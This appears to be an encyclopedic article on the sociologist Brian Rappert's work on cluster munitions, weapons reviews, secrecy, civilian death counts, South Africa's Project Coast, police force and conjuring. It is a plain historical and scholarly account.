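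They based this on the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental regulation. Its milder forms allow regulators to act against a serious threat before it is proved conclusively, while stronger ones require whoever promotes a risky activity to show that it is reasonably safe. Rappert and Moyes treated precaution as a way of conducting the argument, as Rappert later did for dual-use research. They also valued the treaty's requirement that members collect data on victims, which the British government had failed to collect.

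Precaution can also be an argument for using force or keeping a weapon. American officials had used similar reasoning to justify pre-emptive action against terrorism, and a general might say that it is reckless to give up a weapon before finding a good substitute. Reversing the burden of proof means that the army loses the argument when evidence is missing, and that rule still needs a justification. Rappert and Moyes could point to a long record of civilian casualties, which justifies the rule better for cluster munitions than for a weapon nobody has yet used.

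### How much of this was Rappert's doing?

The University of Exeter credits Rappert with formulating the strategy for deciding what the treaty would prohibit. Its impact case study quotes a letter to him from the lead negotiator for more than 300 campaign groups, who calls the change of approach Rappert "initiated" "central to the dynamic of the subsequent campaign". The case study does not name the writer, but describes them as a former co-chair. Moyes was one of the co-chairs of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the alliance of those groups. He may have written the letter, which would mean that Exeter's main evidence came from Rappert's own co-author.

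Borrie gives Rappert less credit. He followed the negotiations closely for the UN's disarmament research institute and drew on more than 90 interviews. In his account, Moyes and Thomas Nash, who coordinated the coalition, shaped much of its thinking in 2004 and 2005, and "others such as Brian Rappert" helped them. However, he titles one section "Out of balance" and a whole chapter "Shifting the burden of proof".

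Part of the argument was also older than Rappert's report. In October 2004 Rae McGrath, a veteran of the landmine campaign, told fellow campaigners to stop discussing technical improvements, since they had no way of knowing whether self-destruct devices would work. He wanted a ban because he thought cluster munitions were indiscriminate by design. His argument supports much the same conclusion as the presumption against them, though he did not propose a procedure for negotiating exceptions.

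Other accounts put less weight on any individual. Docherty, who lobbied states during the talks and interviewed Rappert and Moyes, says the war in Lebanon and the failure of the CCW broke the deadlock. The teaching text *Cluster Munitions* traces the shift in the burden of proof to the broad humanitarian terms in which the talks began. Rappert and colleagues concede that many participants may not have noticed its significance.

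Rappert seems to have been one of several people who developed the argument, and he supplied unusually good evidence about Britain. Borrie's history does not support saying that he "initiated" it. The argument also seems unlikely to have got far without the Lebanon war or a government willing to leave the CCW.

### The states that kept the weapons

The United States, Russia and China stayed outside the treaty. Defenders of cluster munitions said that existing law was adequate if armies followed it, and that the alternatives might do more harm. In November 2007, according to the Acronym Institute, CCW members agreed to negotiate their own proposal "while striking a balance between military and humanitarian considerations". The proposal kept the balancing approach that Rappert and Moyes wanted to replace. It might have brought in some of the largest users, but the talks collapsed in 2011.

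The claim about alternatives is partly factual, but neither side could settle it because nobody had reliable combat failure rates for the whole range of munitions. Without those rates, nobody could say how much danger a barrage of ordinary shells would leave behind compared with cluster munitions.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the military argument more pressing. Both sides used cluster munitions, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first member to leave the treaty. Any further withdrawals in 2026 are unconfirmed. Britain is still a member, but in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Verdirame and Grant ask of that treaty and the landmine ban, "Can we still afford them?" A state that fears invasion has a concrete reason to want the weapons back, which a presumption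 based on past civilian casualties doesn't address.

### From cluster munitions to explosive weapons

Ordinary shells, mortars and bombs also spread blast and fragments over an area, and some fail to explode. Rappert and Moyes therefore asked in 2010 why governments should treat cluster munitions as a special case. They observed that states rarely consider explosive weapons acceptable for policing their own citizens, and proposed that states should not use such weapons among foreign civilians either, unless they could provide evidence that this would not cause unacceptable harm. In a 2012 article for *Social Science & Medicine*, they and Iain Lang presented the problem as one of health as well as law.

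This was a much larger demand than giving up cluster munitions, which armies could replace with other explosives. Giving up explosives in towns would require them to change how they fight. The political declaration that states adopted in 2022 is therefore weaker than the 2008 treaty. It isn't legally binding, and it calls for armies to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas where they may expect civilian harm. Article 36, the British campaign organisation where Moyes is a director, credits him with promoting this framing of the issue. Rappert helped develop the case for it, but it is unclear how far he influenced the declaration.

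### Reviewing weapons before anyone uses them

Campaigners won the bans on landmines and cluster munitions only after those weapons had killed many civilians. In theory, states can act sooner, because Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The campaign organisation Article 36 takes its name from this provision. Rappert and Moyes examined these reviews in their 2012 article with Nash, by then the organisation's director, and Anna Crowe, a lawyer from New Zealand.

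Rappert and his colleagues found public details of formal review procedures in only seven states. Three more probably had them, and another thirteen had said they might have some kind of process. The reviews were often narrow. Officials tended to check whether a weapon belonged to a category that was already illegal, and considered its normal use but not what troops might do with it later. Some states left the decision to military lawyers, and most never reviewed a weapon again after it had been used in combat. Since states do not have to publish the results, outsiders can seldom tell whether a review took place. Rappert and his colleagues knew of few if any cases in which a state had found a problem through a review and then pressed for a new international rule.

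David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described part of the difficulty in 1980. Controls are easiest to introduce early, before anyone can demonstrate harm. By the time the harm is clear, an organisation has spent its money and built careers around the technology. Rappert and colleagues conclude that governments should keep their decisions open to revision and learn from use. They also repeat a recommendation Rappert had applied to CS spray, that officials treat chemical agents more like drugs. Campaigners could press for better reviews of many weapons at once, which would be cheaper than a separate campaign against each.

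However, campaigners have little money, and it is not always clear what entitles them to speak for the people a weapon injures. Fascination with new technology may also draw attention away from weapons that are already killing many people. The proposal depends on governments opening up a process they prefer to keep secret. The authors also considered an international review body politically implausible at the time.

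### Autonomous weapons and AI

The 2012 article has only two short passages on autonomous weapons. The first lists "autonomous military robots" with cyber weapons and directed energy weapons as examples of new ways to apply force, and the authors doubt that anyone has adequate means of checking such technologies against common ideas of right and wrong. In the second, they suggest critics might come to argue that weapons that select targets by sensor and algorithm could be prone to killing the wrong people, may leave nobody properly accountable, and may violate the assumption that humans should control lethal decisions. They do not call for a ban or set out what a treaty should say.

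In 2019 Rappert contributed a chapter, *Can the law regulate the humanitarian effects of technologies?*, to a handbook on war, law and technology. The chapter's title names no particular weapon. The University of Exeter lists his publications up to 2023, and none of the titles is about AI risk or alignment.

Moyes has gone much further. According to Article 36, he promoted "meaningful human control" as an organising idea for the debate on autonomous weapons. Until 2024 he coordinated Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a legal instrument to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. Working with Moyes on other weapons is not evidence that Rappert shares these positions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons within the CCW since 2014 but had not agreed a treaty by November 2026.

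## Secrecy, missing knowledge and police force, 2007 to 2026

Rappert spent about five years in meetings where diplomats, officials and scientists discussed codes of conduct for biologists, and he could not repeat some of what he heard. Such meetings often follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended. The rule does not make clear whether a writer may give a speaker's nationality, or even quote himself, since that would identify one participant. Rappert noticed that people repeated remarks from closed meetings in conversation, including the speakers' names, but he could not recall an arms-control publication that attributed a statement to such a meeting.

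Researchers usually leave such material out without comment. Rappert thought this misled readers, because a smooth account of a negotiation makes the author seem to have understood it, when he had often been guessing from hints and gossip. Anonymity can also make a claim look more general than it is, because readers cannot tell whether the view of "a senior official" was held by many officials or only one.

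Rappert (2009), in *Experimental Secrets*, tried another way of writing about the efforts to devise codes. Some chapters contain snatches of conversation without naming the speakers. To stop other participants from working out who said what, he suggested mixing remarks from several meetings. He also suggested blacking out words, as government censors do, or describing what happened before and after a meeting while conspicuously omitting the meeting itself. In one exchange, somebody jokes that the way to end the threat of bioterrorism is to stop talking about it. A black bar hides the name of the joke's target, and readers cannot tell whether Rappert told the joke, overheard it or was its target.

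In *Revealing and Concealing Secrets in Research*, Rappert (2010) turned these experiments into a general strategy of making readers piece events together from partial information, as he had done. He addressed the article particularly to autoethnographers, who study their own experience, because he thought they had mostly discussed the ethics of exposing people and paid too little attention to what they left out.

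When a gap is visible, readers at least know that something is missing. But the author still chooses which gaps to show, and a black bar can make a trivial remark look important. Rappert accepted that his methods could manipulate readers as much as any other partial story. His methods are also better at conveying what it was like to attend these meetings than at helping anyone judge whether a code would work.

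### How officials handled Iraqi deaths

In *How to Look Good in a War*, Rappert (2012) argued that officials can conceal things by releasing information about a war. His cases came from Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya, and included the claims about Iraq's weapons and the dispute over cluster munitions. The clearest example is the British government's treatment of Iraqi deaths after the 2003 invasion. Rappert and Richard Moyes obtained internal documents on it under the Freedom of Information Act, and Rappert returned to the case in the article *Counting the dead and making the dead count* (Rappert 2021).

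In 2003 and early 2004 officials repeatedly said there was no reliable way to determine how many civilians had died in Iraq. British forces had kept records of Iraqis who died during their significant operations, but nobody had collated them. Later in 2004 researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a survey in *The Lancet*. They estimated that there had been 98,000 excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the war, and attributed most of the violent deaths to coalition air strikes.

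The Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, responded in Parliament that November. Technical advisers had warned against attacking the survey's method, so he criticised its data instead, including the small sample and limited precision. He also said that in many cases a reliable assessment of civilian casualties would be impossible. The government could have addressed the first objection by helping to collect better data, but there would have been no reason to try if a reliable figure was impossible.

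In 2006 the Johns Hopkins team published a second survey, estimating about 655,000 excess deaths. Civil servants repeatedly noted that its data were better. Instead of repeating Straw's criticisms, Lord Triesman, a Foreign Office minister, told the Lords that different legitimate methods had produced very different figures and that the Iraqi government was best placed to monitor deaths.

The figures differed greatly, but they measured different things. The Iraq Body Count project recorded between 14,284 and 16,419 civilian deaths from violence over roughly the period of the first *Lancet* survey. It counted deaths that news stories and other sources had reported, whereas the surveys estimated all additional deaths, reported or not, including those from indirect causes. Ministers cited the gap between the totals as a reason for doubt without explaining that a large gap should be expected given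 this difference.

Straw and Triesman had answered questions, quoted figures and discussed methods, which made the government look open. But they never gave a total that the government would have to answer for. The official inquiry into the war later found that ministers and senior officials had spent more time on which department should handle the issue of civilian casualties than on finding out how many there were.

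The internal documents show that ministers' public doubts differed from the advice they were getting. They don't prove that the figure of 655,000 was right, or that officials had planned the whole sequence. Rappert found that the documents, with their deletions, made the government's strategy harder to characterise.

Miklian (2013) opens his *Review of How to Look Good in a War* by asking whether half the story is better than nothing, and reads Rappert as unsure. The question is awkward for the book because the released documents were themselves half a story. Partial disclosure can mislead people, but it can also give critics evidence, and without these documents Rappert could not have shown what the advisers thought.

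### Brian Balmer and the idea of absence

Rappert developed his general ideas about secrecy with Brian Balmer, who studies the history of Britain's biological warfare programme. In a 2007 chapter on governing weapons of mass destruction, they argued that secrecy limits who knows what, and that the way people keep secrets also affects how they see themselves and work with others. For example, an official who tells an academic that some people know and others only speculate is claiming authority as well as withholding facts.

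They went on to edit *Absence in Science, Security and Policy*, a collection on why some concerns about science never reach the agenda. Rappert uses "absence" to mean what is missing from a debate or a record, such as questions nobody asked, deaths nobody counted or facts somebody withheld. In the opening chapter, *Sensing Absence* (Rappert 2015), he explains that absence always depends on an expectation. A viewer who says that a subject is missing from the evening news must have some idea of how much coverage it deserves. What people see can also lead them to imagine that there is more they can't see. When Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN in 2003, some observers assumed that he was holding stronger evidence back.

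James Revill and Brett Edwards contributed a chapter on acid attacks, whose victims are disproportionately women. They argue that these attacks rely on the toxicity of chemicals and so technically involve chemical weapons under existing treaties, although diplomats rarely describe them that way. Balmer's own chapter is about the first open day at Britain's main biological defence establishment, where staff told visitors what they would and would not see.

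Any debate leaves out countless things, so it can be too easy to claim that something is missing. Making the claim also gives a person a flattering role. In the 1970s the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can prevent people from forming grievances at all. To show this, a researcher may have to say what people's real interests are, even if those people disagree. Rappert was wary of claiming the authority to do this.

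Rappert argues that researchers who say something is missing should ask "For what?" They should state the purpose it would serve and make a limited claim that others can check against that purpose. Someone who wants to commemorate civilians killed in Iraq needs individual records like those of Iraq Body Count, while someone who wants to judge the invasion as a policy needs an estimate of excess deaths. People can also dispute the purpose. Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister at the time of the invasion, told the Iraq inquiry that a death toll would not have altered the military reality because, he said, British forces were not the ones killing civilians.

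Researchers can also compare similar cases, as Rappert did in 2021 with deaths from Covid-19. British agencies had conflicting figures in 2020 too, but they treated this as a problem to fix. In April they added deaths outside hospitals to the daily total. That summer they found that England's figure included people who had tested positive but later died of something else, and removed 5,337 deaths. Rappert calls this pattern, in which officials keep refining the data, a "cascade". He contrasts it with the "leaks" in the Iraq case, where officials treated gaps in the data as a reason not to count.

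Ministers were not much more willing to answer for the deaths after the figures were refined. On 6 May 2020 the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, told Boris Johnson that at least 29,427 people had died, the highest number in Europe. Johnson replied that the data were not yet good enough for international comparisons, although the government had been showing them at its press briefings for weeks.

The comparison with Iraq has an obvious weakness, since Britain was counting its own citizens in peacetime, with working hospitals and death registration. It shows that a count can continue when sources conflict, but not that officials could have produced a full Iraqi total. The military records that nobody collated are better evidence of unwillingness, because British forces already had them.

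### Chandré Gould and Project Coast

In South Africa, Rappert studied Project Coast, the apartheid state's chemical and biological weapons programme, which ran from 1981 to 1995. Even the government did not know what it was keeping secret about the programme. The Trench's *Verification and Transparency* lists the programme's main aims as a defensive capability for the military, chemical agents for crowd control, and the assassination of political activists.

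Chandré Gould, who had also edited *Biosecurity* with Rappert, knew Project Coast well. In 2002 she co-wrote *Secrets and Lies*, a book on the trial of the programme's head, Dr Wouter Basson, and a 300-page report for the UN's disarmament research institute. She, Rappert and Kathryn Smith describe the programme's history in *Opening Spaces through Exhibiting Absences*, a chapter in the 2018 volume *Chemical Bodies*. Project Coast produced screwdrivers and umbrellas that released poison, and chocolates containing botulinum toxin. Basson maintained that such items had innocent purposes, saying, for instance, that cyanide was put in chocolates to show security forces what their enemies could do.

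Many of the documents came to light by luck. In January 1997 detectives caught Basson handing over 1,040 capsules of ecstasy in a sting that eventually led them to steel trunks holding hundreds of sensitive papers. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), set up to examine abuses under apartheid, held public hearings on the programme in 1998. Basson then stood trial on 67 charges, including murder and fraud, and the court convicted him of none. In 2013 the health professions council found him guilty of unethical conduct, but in 2018 legal disputes were still delaying his sentence.

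Project Coast's managers had ordered staff to copy technical records to CD-ROMs and destroy the paper versions. They kept the discs in a small safe inside a larger one, and divided the keys and combinations among the president and two officers. A later review found little on the discs beyond published literature. Even so, when Rappert and Gould interviewed a senior member of the military in 2013, he would not mention the discs on the record. The new government had never been able to assess the material it was guarding, because most of what it knew came from Basson and his colleagues.

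Rappert and Gould designed *The Dis-eases of Secrecy* (2017) to make readers work through this confusion. They divided the book into 548 numbered entries in roughly chronological order. A reader can read the entries in order or follow one of eleven themes, such as "Victims" or "Need to know", by turning to the entry number given at the end of each passage. The same entry can appear in more than one theme, and its meaning can change with the entries around it. They borrowed the technique from Sven Lindqvist's *A History of Bombing*.

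In *Impunity through knowledge management* (2018), a long review of the book for Arms Control Law, the reviewer found this difficult. He took almost a year to write the review and complained that flipping back and forth distracted readers just when they needed to absorb what they had read. He nevertheless doubted that a conventional narrative could have had the same intellectual effect. The difficulty will probably limit how many people the book reaches, which matters for a book about public memory.

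Rappert and Gould are pessimistic about justice. The TRC offered amnesty in exchange for truth, but soldiers who expected their actions to stay hidden had little reason to apply, and most did not. The hope of amnesty also led some people to exaggerate what they had done. In one interview Basson challenged his accusers to produce a single person he had harmed, which was difficult because the programme was secret and had tried to develop undetectable poisons. During Basson's trial a former soldier, Johan Theron, described throwing hundreds of sedated prisoners from an aircraft into the sea, but all attempts to verify this or identify the dead have failed.

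Gould thinks the lack of known victims also explains why the programme is so little remembered by the public. She found nothing about it at the Apartheid Museum or Freedom Park, two major memorial sites. Apart from Frank Chikane, a clergyman who survived poisoning, no victim is clearly associated with it. Basson therefore became the centre of the story, and investigators like Gould ended up speaking for unidentified victims.

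Other governments have also preferred not to reopen the matter. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange declarations about their past programmes, and Rappert and Gould explored whether South Africa should revise its declaration. According to Arms Control Law, their British funders strongly encouraged them to drop this enquiry. Some diplomats saw no urgency, because South Africa had changed its government and ended the programme.

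The two researchers and Smith also presented the history in *Poisoned Pasts*, an exhibition that opened at the Nelson Mandela Foundation in October 2016. They could find only one original artefact to display, a collection of modified screwdrivers and other fragments from Basson's trial. They made cardboard replicas of a safe and an animal restraint chair, and arranged the panels so that visitors could not see the whole exhibition at once.

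### Tasers, digital evidence and deaths caused by police

Rappert had begun his work on weapons with CS spray and stun guns, and he returned to the subject of police force with the criminologist Abi Dymond. Dymond had spent nearly a decade at the Omega Research Foundation, a British organisation that researches police and security equipment. According to the University of Exeter's *Professor Abi Dymond* page, Taser International paid her travel costs in November 2014, when she attended a conference and presented her research to its senior managers. In 2015 she and Rappert argued that outside bodies should examine how police select such weapons and report their use, as well as how officers use them.

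Dymond then applied this to prisons and police cells. Independent monitors visit these places to prevent torture, but had little guidance on weapons and restraints. In 2018 she and Omega published a practical guide with checklists of questions, which they and their partners sent to more than 60 national monitoring bodies. Norway's monitors used it to challenge draft police rules on pepper spray in cells, and the authorities introduced stricter safeguards. Jamaica's police watchdog used it alongside other sources and issued nine new recommendations.

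The University of Exeter's case study for the 2021 national research assessment, *Enhancing the prevention of torture and misuse of 'less lethal' weapons*, credits this influence to "Dymond and Rappert's research". Its details show that Dymond deserves most of the credit, because she led the research and drafting and ran much of the training, while Rappert gave advice. His earlier papers had identified the problem. In 2004 he pointed out that few people had considered what the UN's principles on police weapons meant in practice.

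He also joined Dana Wilson-Kovacs and others in an ethnographic study of digital forensics (the examination of computers, phones and other devices for evidence) in England and Wales. Their papers cover how police manage the demand for examinations, how staff investigate indecent material online, and how examiners turn large amounts of data into evidence of an offence. As with casualty figures, someone has to decide what to look for before anyone can use the data as evidence.

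The lethal force monitor, which tracks police use of lethal force around the world, combined his interests in policing and in counting deaths. Rappert, Dymond and their Exeter colleague Stephen Skinner received £67,000 from the Open Society Foundations for a first project in 2020, and £86,871 for a second that ran from 2021 to 2023. In 2021 they and other researchers published a report on deaths in Western Europe. The monitor's website launched on 14 May 2024, according to University of Exeter News' *Brian Rappert* page.

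Which countries the site covers, exactly which deaths it counts and what it has found remain unconfirmed. The definition matters because a count limited to fatal shootings would miss people who die after a Taser shock or during restraint. Countries that record deaths carefully may also look worse than countries that do not.

The University of Exeter lists Rappert as a professor of sociology. It is unconfirmed whether he has changed post recently or published anything from 2024 to 2026.

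### Learning to deceive

Rappert had by then also taken up conjuring. In *Performing Deception* (Rappert 2022), he describes learning magic as a novice, through written instructions, a masterclass and performances for small groups. He soon found that he could not learn from instructions how to respond to the people in front of him. Once he knew how a trick worked, he also had more trouble imagining how it looked to someone who did not.

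The philosopher Jason Leddington defines magic as an apparent display of the impossible, in which the performer rules out every explanation the audience might think of. Rappert objects that few of the tricks he has encountered go that far. He is more interested in what performers and spectators do together. A magician relies on spectators to look where he directs them and follow his requests, even though they know he is deceiving them. To hide a method, the magician uses many of the gestures and explanations that people use to show they are being open.

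This resembles Rappert's account of ministers who concealed things by releasing information. But the MPs who asked about Iraqi deaths, unlike most magicians' audiences, had not agreed to be deceived.
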